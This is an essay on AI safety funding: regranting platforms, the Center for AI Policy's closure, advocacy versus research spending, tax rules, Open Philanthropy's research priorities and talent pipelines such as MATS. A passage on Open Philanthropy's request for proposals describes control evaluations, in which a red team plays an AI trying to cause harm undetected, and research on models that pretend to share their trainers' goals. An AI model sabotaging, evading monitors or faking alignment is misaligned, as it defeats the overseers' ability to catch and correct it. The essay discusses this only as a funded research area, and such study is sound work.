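Regranting needs even less agreement, because each regrantor on Manifund decides alone, and the money can arrive within days. This process suits small projects that a regrantor already understands, because a long investigation could cost more than the grant. The choices depend heavily on whom the regrantor happens to know, but the proposals and grants are public, so outsiders can see them and object.

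Someone who worked at Manifund said that, as of late 2024, it had never received money from Open Philanthropy. This person guessed that Open Philanthropy had first found Manifund too hard to assess, and later worried about speakers at Manifest, a conference run by a related organisation. If that guess is right, a project that was once too obscure to fund can become too controversial before it is ever an easy grant to make.

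Donors can also give to projects directly on Manifund. Lightcone sought $1 million there, and Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure* shows that it raised $82,005. Lightcone could raise money elsewhere, so this may not be its total support, but it suggests that one appeal to small donors won't easily replace a large funder.

The former Long-Term Future Fund made grants of roughly $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. Its managers could also find outside donors for projects. The fund's *December 2021* (2021) report lists $50,000 for alignment research by John Wentworth, an independent researcher, which the managers recommended to a private funder. A fund with little money can still help people whom larger funders overlook, if other donors trust its managers' judgement.

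Longview runs a fund for research on digital minds, the area Berger had named in 2024. The fund is open to donors who give more than $100,000. Longview reports to them privately so that it can support riskier or confidential projects. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge the fund's results.

Even supporters of such research disagree about what to fund, so a new fund can fill the gap one donor left and still disappoint others who wanted it filled. One critic feared that the fund would mainly recruit people to study whether today's AI systems are conscious, and wanted research on which digital minds should exist in the far future instead. The fund's manager shared the long-term aim but thought that broad research and recruitment were among the best ways to pursue it.

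### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's own answer is a joint grant round based on the S-process. In his launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, he promised a round every three months and a short application form. Evaluators can ignore subjects they know little about, which should reduce the strain that SFF's recommenders described. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, and the platform normally charges another 3%.

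Funders can choose projects themselves, follow evaluators or bring their own. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one has $3 million and thinks a project should get $100,000, while the other has $1 million and thinks it should get $150,000. They pay $75,000 and $25,000 of the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone. No funder can block a grant that another wants to make.

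Moskovitz was one of the largest funders of the first round, although Good Ventures had stopped supporting Lightcone. Each funder on the platform controls their own money, as Moskovitz had asked for in 2024, so his participation is less of a reversal than it seems.

By November 2026 Lightcone Commons had decided the round's grants and published a report on them. The fullest account of one person's choices is an evaluator's post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026). The evaluator directed about $5 million and earned $100,000 for part-time work. About 53% of the money went to policy, 26% to improving how people reason and share information, 17% to advocacy and 4% to AI safety research. The evaluator's list of grants included $700,000 for rationality meetups, though other evaluators' recommendations may have covered part of that. So at least some work connected with the rationality community received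 funding after Good Ventures withdrew.

The evaluator had expected to direct less money, and heard that the total was probably so large because their list differed so much from the others. That makes sense, since a funder gains little from a second adviser who agrees with the first. But it also gives evaluators, who earn a share of what they direct, a reason to depart from the consensus even when it is right.

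Between 30% and 40% of the evaluator's money went to people the evaluator was close to or had another clear conflict of interest with. The evaluator told the funders about these conflicts, and funders vetoed some recommendations, presumably only for their own money. The evaluator is also frank in the post about weak reasoning, and couldn't remember the full details of one $100,000 recommendation.

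Even this unusual list relied on reputation. The evaluator preferred policy groups that acquaintances in US politics respected, and advised future applicants to name people who knew and respected their project. The evaluator also had recommendations for any wealthy person able to give to Republicans. This suggests that promising right-of-centre work was less scarce than Muehlhauser had found it in 2024, at least by one evaluator's standards.

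These funds share funders and evaluators, so they are less independent of each other than they may appear. Tallinn, SFF's main funder, was also one of the largest funders of the first Lightcone round. Habryka helped design both systems and personally selects the Lightcone evaluators whom funders don't bring themselves. Mowshowitz evaluates applications for both, and the Long-Term Future Fund planned to put about $2 million into the first Lightcone round. If all these funds turn down a founder, the rejections may reflect the judgment of only a handful of people. A donor who wants to find what these funds missed could bring in an evaluator from outside this group, which would add more independence than another fund with the same advisers.

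## Work that is easy to judge and work that is not

Even an evaluator from outside the usual circle would find some projects much harder to judge than others. Legibility is how easily an outsider can see what a piece of work is for and whether it succeeded. A course that promises to train 30 engineers is legible on both counts. Lobbying usually has an obvious purpose, but its success is hard to judge because many groups can claim credit when a law passes. With mathematical theory, success is often easier to judge than purpose, because a specialist can check a proof without knowing how it would make an AI system safer.

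Work can be easy to judge without being prestigious or important. An unknown student can get a clear result by measuring how often a chatbot reveals passwords. Prestigious work can also be hard to judge, as when a famous professor wins admiration for a research plan even though no one can say what would count as success. Counting how often a chatbot swears is easy, but a model that never swears could still be dangerous.

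### Why funders favour results they can see

A preference for legible work can be sensible. Suppose a funder receives ten legible proposals worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and can tell which is which. It also receives ten illegible proposals with the same spread of values, but it can't tell them apart, so it expects 5.5 from each. If it can afford five grants, it should fund the five best legible proposals, which are worth 40 in total.

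The preference reduces the total value of the grants when the funder can afford more of them. With 15 grants, the funder should support the same five legible proposals and all ten illegible ones, for a total value of 95, because a sixth legible proposal is worth only 5. A funder who supported every legible proposal before considering an illegible one would get 82.5, about 13% less.

Having to justify grants to somebody else makes that mistake more likely. A grantmaker may have a well-founded hunch about an illegible project but struggle to defend it in a memo to senior staff or a donor. Even funders with fewer people to convince avoid what they can't assess. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), which reports on a round that funded 42 of 654 applications, says the organisers passed over some great ideas because they couldn't evaluate them deeply enough to feel comfortable.

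Young researchers who see grants going to measurable experiments have good reason to propose them too, so the funder receives fewer proposals of other kinds. After a few years the funder may conclude that nobody has good ideas outside the areas it supports.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for laws strong enough to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Its main proposal was a licensing system for powerful models, with independent auditors and emergency powers for the government. It closed in 2025, after about two years, because it ran out of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had supported it more than once, but by the end all the large AI safety funders had turned it down.

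CAIP's activity was easy to count. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staffers, ran eight briefings that reached more than 150 of them, and persuaded three offices to change draft bills. When asked, in effect, whether any of this had reduced the risk from AI, a former employee said nobody really knew. Much of the work was building relationships for a later, critical moment, and the number of meetings can't show how useful those relationships would have been.

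Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, blamed the funders in a series of seven essays. He estimated from LinkedIn profiles that US AI governance (the laws, policies and institutions that control how companies develop and use AI) had three researchers for every advocate, and he thought there should be more advocates than researchers. He listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed, often several years earlier, but that nobody had turned into detailed legal text or urged legislators to adopt, and he argued that more research would only add to the list.

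The list of finished but unused ideas is better evidence than the ratio of researchers to advocates. A field might well need three researchers for every advocate, so the ratio alone doesn't show whether another researcher or another advocate would help more. The list suggests that another researcher would add little, unless legislators have ignored the ideas because they are bad or have no chance of passing.

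Green-Lowe attributed the imbalance to grantmakers funding what they know. He went through the staff of five funders and counted one definite expert in political advocacy, five possible experts, weighted at a half, and ten people with a little political experience, weighted at 15%. That made the equivalent of five experts. The same method gave 19 researchers, a ratio of nearly four to one. He also found nobody working on AI safety grants who had been a grantmaker at a traditional foundation.

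The weights were his own, and he counted some recent graduates as researchers. The ratio might also arise because people who believe that research is the best way to make AI safe tend to become researchers, and would tend to fund research if they later became grantmakers. Their grants would then reflect an opinion they held before they had professional loyalties. Hiring lobbyists as grantmakers might change the grants under either explanation, but it would correct a mistake only if that opinion is wrong.

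### Would written criteria have helped?

Green-Lowe's other complaint was that the funders used no proper scoring system. Before CAIP, he spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. Applicants knew in advance how many points they could earn for each result, such as up to eight for providing as many apartments as they had pledged. Independent judges scored whatever the organisers couldn't measure, and everyone could see the final ranking.

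The AI safety funders told CAIP much less about how they judged its work. In its rejection email, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skills, and concluded that CAIP's counterfactual impact fell short of an "especially high bar" for groups that lobby. It didn't explain where that bar was. One SFF evaluator admitted to mainly deferring to people in Washington. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form rejection. It scored applications from −5 to +5 and at one point required an average of 2.9, but its managers had no shared definition of a 3.

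It would be wrong to conclude that nobody had written anything down. Open Philanthropy had published six criteria for AI governance grants:

- the theory of change, meaning the applicant's account of how the work would lead to the intended result
- track record
- strategic judgement
- awareness of risks
- cost-effectiveness
- scale

Green-Lowe knew about these and objected that they came without weights or scores. He read the rejection as touching on at most three of them.

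Scoring suits homelessness services because anyone can count beds. In AI policy, a scoring system could easily reward the wrong things. Giving points for congressional meetings would have favored CAIP and encouraged every other group to book meetings with junior staffers who had no influence. One grantmaker raised this worry with Green-Lowe, who replied that funders could also score the quality of meetings, and could overrule the total if they explained why. The second suggestion is stronger, because a grantmaker who must write down why a project deserves money despite a low score has to examine a hunch they might otherwise simply act on. But once most decisions depend on such explanations, the scores have little effect on who gets funded.

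A Long-Term Future Fund manager once suggested comparing research and advocacy in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A $2 million grant that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 micro-dooms at $20,000 each. The manager later decided that such estimates were too difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative guesses. Green-Lowe thought that even a rough order of magnitude would help. It might help if grantmakers could narrow their estimates that far. But if a grantmaker's range for CAIP ran from 1 to 1,000 micro-dooms, each could cost anywhere from $2,000 to $2 million, and the cost per micro-doom of almost any rival project would fall within that range.

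### Other reasons CAIP lost its funding

CAIP hired too quickly and put some people in jobs that didn't suit them. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. One was Thomas Larsen, who had good connections in AI safety and left in spring 2024, less than a year after co-founding CAIP. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than expected and preferred research and writing. Green-Lowe thought funders had given Larsen's departure far too much weight.

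The former employee first assumed that funders opposed advocacy in general, but then gave more weight to CAIP's own shortcomings after people who knew the funders said these had mattered more. Open Philanthropy's other grants support this explanation. In August 2024, it recommended $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a larger group that also lobbies Congress. Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some right-of-centre advocacy may have narrowed the choice of grantees, but CAIP worked with both parties.

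One reader of Green-Lowe's essays thought outsiders should defer to the funders, who had seen CAIP's case and still declined to fund it. Several refusals are some evidence against a project, but weaker evidence if the funds all asked the same few people in Washington.

### Advocacy against research

The broader claim that the field spends too little on advocacy doesn't depend on whether CAIP was any good. Michael Dickens argued for it in a review of 34 areas of work and 77 organisations, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned. Rethink Priorities prepared the summary, which includes an estimate that work to get safety ideas adopted receives less than 10% as much funding as research does. The organisation adds that work such as demonstrating AI's dangers to decision-makers or organising peaceful public action can be less "prestigious" than research but may do more good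 if transformative AI arrives soon.

The estimate is less reliable than it looks. Dickens didn't seriously try to measure spending on research against spending on policy and advocacy, and he relied on Green-Lowe's three-to-one ratio for the number of people. His review therefore adds a separate argument for advocacy without independently measuring how neglected it is. He also chose to focus on advocacy and on AI's effects on animals before looking for projects, partly because other funders were already searching for neglected technical research and knew more about it than he did. He had three months and no background in policy. His review can't show that advocacy is more neglected than a branch of technical research he didn't examine.

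Dickens's best argument is about timing. Ideally, he writes, researchers would spend 10 to 20 years working out how to govern AI, and advocates would then press for whatever the researchers agreed on. But the summary gives a 25–75% chance that transformative AI arrives within five to ten years. If it does, a decent bill now is more useful than an excellent report in 2040. His two main recommendations on extinction risk were therefore to talk to policymakers and to write legislation.

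The main counterargument is that advocacy can backfire. A failed research project usually just wastes money, but a clumsy campaign can turn one party against AI safety or help pass a bad law that nobody repeals. Suppose a research grant has a 20% chance of doing 10 units of good and otherwise does nothing, while an advocacy grant has a 30% chance of doing the same amount of good and a 10% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Both do 2 units of good on average, but a grantmaker who expects to be blamed for any harm will choose the research.

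Dickens answers that somebody has to take this risk eventually, because policies don't pass unless people advocate for them. He thinks waiting makes sense only if later advocacy would be safer, and he has seen few people argue that. He also reviewed the effects of protests and found that peaceful ones increased public support. He infers that milder methods are unlikely to backfire, though he acknowledges having no direct evidence for this. The inference is doubtful, because a campaign can win over the public while annoying the few officials who are writing the bill.

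Dickens also believes that much past advocacy about AI risk backfired, because it encouraged people to build AI by telling them how important it would be. He considers this mistake predictable and avoidable. But the people who made it were presumably trying to avoid mistakes too, which is a reason for funders to want more evidence of good judgement from advocates than from researchers. The disagreement is over how much more evidence to require, and funders haven't stated their standard clearly enough for anyone to check whether it is too high.

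### Lobbying and the tax code

US tax law gives donors another reason to avoid lobbying groups. A 501(c)(3) nonprofit can take tax-deductible gifts, but it may do only a little lobbying and may not support candidates. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit, but donors can't deduct their gifts. Many company matching schemes and donor-advised funds, which hold money already set aside for charity, won't give to a 501(c)(4). Private foundations can, but they face extra paperwork. The case for funding neglected work needs specific reasons for the neglect, and tax status is one, because it has little to do with how much good a group does.

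In a May 2026 essay on a forum for effective altruists, one writer urged donors to give less money to AI safety but give it to 501(c)(4) groups. The writer pointed out that the AI industry had spent over $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) had spent $310,000.

That is a ratio of more than 300 to one, but it compares a single group with a whole industry, and companies lobby about many aspects of AI besides catastrophic risk. The former CAIP employee guessed that direct advocacy across the field received about $20 million a year, or 2.5% of all spending on AI safety, with a 90% confidence interval of 1% to 15%. Even at 15%, advocacy would receive much less than research, but that share is six times the best guess.

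The essay's author also searched Coefficient Giving's list of 158 AI grants from 2025 and found only three for policy work. A commenter quickly named five more policy grants, each over $1 million, including grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for a New American Security. The author conceded that searching for the word "policy" wasn't a reliable method, but replied that these recipients were all 501(c)(3) organisations and so could do little lobbying.

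Another commenter thought the essay was wrong to divide groups by tax status. Several 501(c)(3) groups campaign publicly about extinction risk, including MIRI and PauseAI, and most of them were short of money too. If so, tax law can't fully explain the funding gap, and part of it is probably due to funders' dislike of this kind of advocacy.

The essay's tax calculation is more solid. Since 2026, US donors have been unable to deduct gifts worth up to the first 0.5% of their income, and for top earners each deductible dollar saves at most 35 cents of federal tax. Take a donor who earns $5 million and gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3):

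| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gift | $1,000,000 |
| Part with no deduction (0.5% of income) | $25,000 |
| Part with a deduction | $975,000 |
| Tax saved (35%) | $341,250 |
| Real cost to the donor | $658,750 |

The donor could give $658,750 to a lobbying group at the same personal cost, so the lobbying group has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. This difference can disappear for smaller gifts. Someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 gets no federal deduction, so a gift to either type of group costs the same. State taxes change these figures, and so do gifts of shares, which can also save capital gains tax.

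### Work behind the scenes

Muehlhauser, Coefficient's head of AI policy, thinks lack of political will is the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He wants people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to argue for that view loudly and often. But he credits most of the concrete progress to dozens of people who worked for years mostly out of public view. His examples include the network of government AI safety institutes, the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies' safety policies, and export controls on advanced chips.

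Muehlhauser's examples don't favour research over advocacy, because somebody had to persuade officials or executives to adopt each one. They suggest that public campaigns and registered lobbying are only part of the effort to influence policy, which makes comparisons like $310,000 against $100 million less informative. His team funds the less visible work, so he sees more of it than most people do but also has an interest in believing it succeeds. Outsiders can't easily check, because when a hundred people help to draft a code, it is rarely clear which of them made a difference.

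Writing technical standards is a good example. A law may require companies to test their models properly, and a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) can define what a proper test is. The meetings are long and often tedious. Large companies employ people whose main job is to attend and make sure the standard suits the company. An academic who advises several governments and international bodies says the few AI safety specialists who take part fit it in around teaching, research and fundraising.

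The same academic thinks funders find this work harder to assess than something flashy such as *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI. But standards work is easier to assess than it first appears. A funder could ask which meetings a specialist attended, what wording they proposed and whether the final text includes it. The answers wouldn't prove that the wording made anyone safer, but they are at least as informative as a paper's citation count.

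### What Open Philanthropy asked researchers to study

Technical researchers face a similar problem. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. It identified the eight areas that staff most wanted to fund and three where they would set a high bar.

| Group of areas | Areas | Stars | Daggers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
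| Attacking and defending models | 5 | 4 | 0 | Finding inputs that make a model break its developer's rules |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Testing when a model pretends to share its trainers' goals |
| Seeing inside models | 7 | 1 | 1 | Using a model's internal activity to catch harmful actions |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating the chance of very rare bad behaviour |
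| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | New plans for aligning superintelligence |

One starred area was "control evaluations", which test whether people could use an AI system safely even if it were working against them. A blue team designs a way to get useful work out of the system while watching for sabotage. A red team plays the part of the AI and tries to cause harm before the blue team catches it. Anyone can then see how often the red team succeeded and how much useful work the blue team got done.

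The three areas marked with daggers offer no such score. They were conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI, entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence, and new kinds of models that would be easier to understand. Open Philanthropy (2025) wrote in its guide to the areas that conceptual work had long had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that in all three areas its staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones.

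Any funder should hesitate over an area that has made little progress despite years of effort. But if one funder's staff can't judge the proposals in an area, a funder with different staff might do well there. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this limitation, saying that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and wasn't meant to rank the most important ones.

Open Philanthropy also expected many current safety techniques to fail once AI systems could outsmart the people overseeing them. It thought researchers had put little effort into superintelligence relative to the importance of the problem. By its own account, new plans for aligning superintelligence were important and neglected. Its doubts were about whether the work was tractable and whether it could choose well among the plans.

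Its advice could also steer people who might have had a good plan. It encouraged applicants with several ideas to avoid the areas marked with daggers and ideally pick one marked with a star. A researcher who follows that advice gains experience in the starred area and may later help evaluate proposals there. The next list could then favor the same areas, even if nobody has learned anything new about which areas matter most.

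Open Philanthropy did leave some room for work that is harder to judge. It offered grants of three to six months for people to develop an ambitious plan, find partners and get advice, which is a cheap way to make an idea clear enough to judge before paying for the whole project. It also starred research on models that pretend to share their trainers' goals, although it called the danger speculative. A speculative problem can still attract money if someone has found an experiment that bears on it.

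Policy researchers and advocates had a separate request, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which stayed open until January 2026 and typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year. Advocates could apply, since Open Philanthropy's technical guide referred advocacy proposals there, but the six subjects listed in the governance request, such as law and strategic analysis, sound more like research than advocacy.

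### Could easy problems be the wrong ones to solve?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, goes further and argues that solving legible problems could do harm. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai applies the word to problems instead of projects. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure to them or falls in a blind spot. The argument has four steps:

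1. Leaders are unlikely to release a powerful AI system while they can see that a serious problem remains unsolved.
2. They may well release it if the remaining problems are ones they don't understand.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward.
4. An earlier release leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.

Suppose a legible problem will take six years to solve and an illegible one will take eight. Leaders wait only for the legible problem to be solved, so they release the system in year six, two years too early. If a donor pays for more work on the legible problem and researchers solve it in four years, the release comes four years too early. If the donor instead pays someone to make the illegible problem clear to leaders, the leaders wait until year eight. This is why Dai considers making a problem legible almost as good as solving it. For the same reason,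 a research group may need to move on once everyone understands its problem.

The example works only if leaders wait, and many readers doubted that they would. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". If the company in the example will release its system in year five regardless, solving the legible problem by year four makes the system safer and has no downside.

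Dai replied that the argument could apply only to problems that would delay a release. With that restriction the argument holds, but it covers fewer problems. Companies do seem to wait for some fixes, such as those that stop a model from helping people make biological weapons. It is much less clear that they would hold back a profitable model because of an open question about whether it might one day deceive its overseers. Much of the research that Open Philanthropy starred concerns questions like this one, so the argument gives donors little reason to avoid it.

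Work on some legible problems may also prepare people to work on illegible ones. Dai attributes this reply to Christiano, who worked on training models with human feedback partly to learn how to align much more capable ones. If people need the first skill to acquire the second, skipping the legible work saves no time. Dai disputes the details of this dependence and asks whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

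A problem can also be obvious to one group and obscure to another. One commenter recalled a 2023 talk in which the researcher Buck Shlegeris described choosing problems that AI companies weren't yet working on. Many technical researchers may believe they already follow Dai's advice, because executives and politicians don't understand what they study. They may also expect some problems to become clear to others as AI improves and more people see it go wrong. Dai is more pessimistic, particularly about philosophical problems.

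Dai's list *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* includes the human tendency to overlook risks while trying to do good, and the danger that AI systems will be too poor at philosophy to be trusted with safety research. It is hard to imagine a red team testing either one. The reader who brought up Grok suspected that many such problems are neglected for good reason, and said Dai's argument might draw scarce researchers away from urgent work. The reader also asked why philosophical questions couldn't wait until people had built an AI system that would accept correction. After Dai replied, the reader acknowledged the drawback that people might correct such a system badly.

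Dai also thinks MIRI concentrates too much on the danger that a misaligned AI will take over. If researchers found a convincing solution to that problem, the public would lose its main reason to support the halt that campaigners want, even if other dangers remained.

The most useful point in Dai's essay for a funder may be that problems leaders can't understand are often ones funders can't understand either. A large foundation has limited ways to deal with this, especially when it is short of grantmakers. A specialist with a modest income may have an advantage. One suggestion is that such people save a tenth of their income and give it away once or twice a year, when they know enough to make the case for a project without relying on anyone else's opinion. A few months' salary might let an unknown researcher produce something that a foundation's staff can assess. The donor will often know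 the recipient personally and may have nobody to point out a mistake, so this works best for projects that would do little harm if they failed.

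## How funding and status direct talent

A grant covering a few months' salary can change one researcher's plans. A large funder influences thousands of careers, because its grants create jobs and help make some of those jobs look impressive. A grant to a famous organisation may bring able people into AI safety, or it may draw them away from places that need them more.

The argument that prominent projects help has four steps:

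1. Able people prefer employers they have heard of.
2. Many of them would otherwise have worked on something other than AI safety.
3. They learn things there that they couldn't easily learn elsewhere.
4. Some of them later take those skills to neglected work.

Critics think status draws people towards a few crowded jobs, where one more good applicant hardly matters, while useful but less glamorous jobs stay unfilled. In *The career and the community*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. The people who give out money and career advice in effective altruism mostly work at the movement's own organisations, so newcomers admire those jobs. Each organisation encourages as many people as possible to apply. This makes it more selective and therefore more prestigious, which attracts still more applicants.

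Ngo thought most graduates should spend their first few years building skills and contacts, often outside the movement. He guessed that a new graduate takes between six months and two years to become more of a help than a burden, and he expected people to do far more good later in their careers. This advice is weaker for anyone who expects transformative AI within five years, because their later career may come too late.

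### How many people work on AI safety

Estimates of the field's size disagree. A September 2025 count of AI safety organisations found about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022, but it missed many academics and company staff. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, an April 2026 post announcing a training programme by the organisations Kairos and Constellation, puts the number at a few thousand researchers, plus a few hundred people in other roles, such as managing programmes and running organisations.

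Kairos and Constellation also expect about 20 research fellowships to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026. That is around twice the whole workforce in the 2025 count, though it includes some people more than once because they attend several fellowships. Many fellowships still accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's publications on hiring.

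MATS, the fellowship that began as a student project at Stanford, is slightly less selective. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers for summer 2026, a rate of 5.7%. Three cohorts earlier it had 878 applicants, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

### Do prominent programmes bring people in?

Those numbers fit the claim that able people like prominent employers, but people also take jobs for practical reasons. Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, writes in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that he joined partly because "cool people" worked there. He also had no other AI safety job open to him and was running out of savings.

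The second step is harder to test. MATS says that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, but its applicants already wanted to work in the field, and some would have done so without the fellowship. In summer 2026, MATS offered places to 126 people and put 63 on a waiting list. Comparing the two groups' careers over a few years would give a rough idea of how much the fellowship adds. The Dutch study made a similar comparison between researchers who narrowly won or missed research grants.

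When MATS surveyed its alumni in late 2025 about how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary, and successful alumni were probably more likely to answer. Even so, it is striking that respondents mentioned a stronger résumé almost as often as skill, because new skills make the whole field more capable, whereas a stronger résumé mainly helps its owner get a job ahead of somebody else. The résumé would benefit the field too if it helped employers find people they would have missed.

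Some evidence supports the last step, in which people move on to neglected work. Around 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an AI safety organisation, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. Hazell left Coefficient for Astralis, a smaller and newer funder. But Kairos and Constellation say that research fellows rarely go on to jobs outside research, and that fellowships are better at turning undecided people into researchers than the reverse. A few MATS alumni have gone into AI development instead. In 2024, MATS listed two at Anthropic who worked at least partly on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities.

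It is unclear how many alumni join the big AI companies. The survey's table lists about 95% of respondents at AI safety organisations and 81% at leading AI companies, so most respondents must be counted in both groups. I would not read much into either figure on its own.

 The columns overlap too much to show how many people left independent groups for companies.

One researcher estimated in early 2026 that Anthropic alone employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. This is an opinion, since no public data measure skill this way. The 2025 count listed 40 people at Anthropic out of about 620 in technical AI safety, so each would have to count for more than 14 people elsewhere for Anthropic to have most of the talent. The count probably missed many of Anthropic's staff. If the true number were 200, each would have to count for about three, which is easier to believe but still a guess.

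### What one hire adds

The effect of good people crowding into famous organizations depends on who would otherwise have taken their jobs. Suppose Maya has two offers. In a research job at a famous laboratory, she would do 100 units of good a year, but the laboratory's second choice would do 90, so she would add only 10. In an operations job at a little-known nonprofit, she would do 60 units a year, and she would add all 60 because the nonprofit has found nobody else it would hire.

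If Maya takes the laboratory job, the runner-up might leave the field or take another AI safety job, worth 40 units, that would otherwise stay empty. The table shows the total good the two of them do when the gap between them at the laboratory is 10 units and when it is 32.

| Maya's choice | What the runner-up does | Total with a gap of 10 | Total with a gap of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Leaves the field | 100 | 100 |
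| Laboratory | Takes the other AI safety job | 140 | 140 |
| Nonprofit | Takes the laboratory job | 150 | 128 |

Maya should join the laboratory if the gap is the larger one and the runner-up will stay in the field. One survey of employers implied a gap of about that size, roughly a third of the job's value. A critic thought this estimate was far too high, especially for junior jobs.

According to 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019), how much better the best applicant is than the second best depends on how ability varies among applicants. If ability follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of 100 applicants is only about 4% better than the second best, and the best of 1,000 about 3% better. But if people twice as productive are always a quarter as common, the best applicant is typically about 41%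 better than the second best, however many apply.

Employers also have to recognise the best applicant. MATS (2026) found that in three cohorts, applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in the ratings mentors later gave. A coding test helped predict who was admitted but not how well they did. Mentors rated only the people who were admitted, so these results understate how informative applications are. Still, if an employer can barely tell its first choice from its second, it will on average lose little when the first declines.

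### A famous employer with no runner-up

A prominent employer can receive many applications and still have no second candidate it wants to hire. Muehlhauser described this problem at Coefficient in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026). When a strong candidate turns Coefficient down, it often ends up with one fewer grantmaker, and his team routinely hires fewer people than it planned. He wrote that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

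A minimum standard can leave jobs unfilled even when many people apply. If Coefficient wants six grantmakers and only five of 1,500 applicants meet its standard, each of those five fills a job that would otherwise stay empty. More fame brings more applications, but that helps only if some of the extra applicants meet the standard.

Coefficient sets that standard itself, so a reader asked why it didn't make an offer to the runner-up. Muehlhauser answered that it sometimes does, but that managers' time is scarce too. This can be a good reason not to hire. A weaker hire might direct $15 million a year but take up a fifth of the time of a manager who could otherwise direct $100 million, so Coefficient would lose $20 million of grants to gain $15 million. If the new person needed only a tenth of the manager's time, hiring them would be worthwhile. Coefficient hasn't published figures that would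 show which case is more realistic, and some readers suspected that it just liked being exclusive.

MATS found the same problem across the field. After 23 interviews with employers, researchers and funders, it concluded that organisations were extremely selective because they lacked senior people to supervise juniors. Hazell thinks senior people are even scarcer than junior grantmakers, so Coefficient may struggle to find the extra managers that one reader suggested it hire.

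Muehlhauser had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied. A rejected applicant later posted an email in which Coefficient said it had received over 1,500 applications. This shows that applicants weren't scarce, but qualified ones may have been, so it doesn't prove that the shortage was imaginary, as readers concluded. Pleas for more applicants do waste people's time, though. If each application took three hours, the 1,500 applicants together spent more than two years of full-time work, mostly for nothing. The blogger Scott Alexander said this was the main reason he had stopped urging suitable friends to answer such posts.

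Muehlhauser also said that generalist jobs often suited people straight out of university, and named four early hires who had done well. In September another reader, Jenna Parr, pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Four people are too few to show that the team favours those universities. But if Coefficient does use a university's name as a proxy for quality, it may have turned away some of its missing runners-up too soon.

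### Would another grantmaker make a difference?

Alexander had a more basic objection. He thought five groups (Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell) could each use another $10 million, and he asked why they were still short if Coefficient had more money than it could give away. SFF's part-time evaluators, sometimes including Alexander, move millions of dollars after a month or two. He argued that either this works and Coefficient could do it too, or it does harm and SFF should stop.

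Muehlhauser gave four reasons for the gaps. Two don't depend on staffing: a group may want other donors, or its extra spending may fall below the funding bar. The other two come from a lack of staff time. Coefficient can't investigate new requests from recent grantees every few months, and some groups are still waiting for it to consider a renewal or a larger grant. More grantmakers would shorten those delays, but Muehlhauser didn't say which reason applied to which group, so his answer doesn't show whether a shortage of grantmakers caused the gaps. Another reader noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five groups, most of them within the past year.

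He also said that his team would use most of its new staff time for "active" grantmaking, which SFF hardly does. Active grantmakers look for a gap in the field, design a project to fill it and recruit a founder. This takes far more time per dollar than judging applications. Alexander's five groups are therefore a weaker objection than they first seem, but the case for hiring more staff depends on how well active grantmaking works.

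Aaron Scher made this point in the same discussion. He thought Coefficient had plenty of money but too few strong applicants, so it wasn't obvious that the field needed more grantmakers, who might do more good by running projects themselves. He wanted much more evidence that active grantmaking succeeds before he would consider joining.

So far the public evidence is a handful of success stories. 80,000 Hours describes one in which Coefficient gave seed money to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other offers. A Coefficient grantmaker thinks they probably wouldn't have founded their organisation if the grant had come more slowly. In another, Hazell encouraged a policy research group to start a fellowship it had already been considering. Hazell says many of the most impressive cases are confidential. Without a list of failures, outsiders can't tell how often the method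 works.

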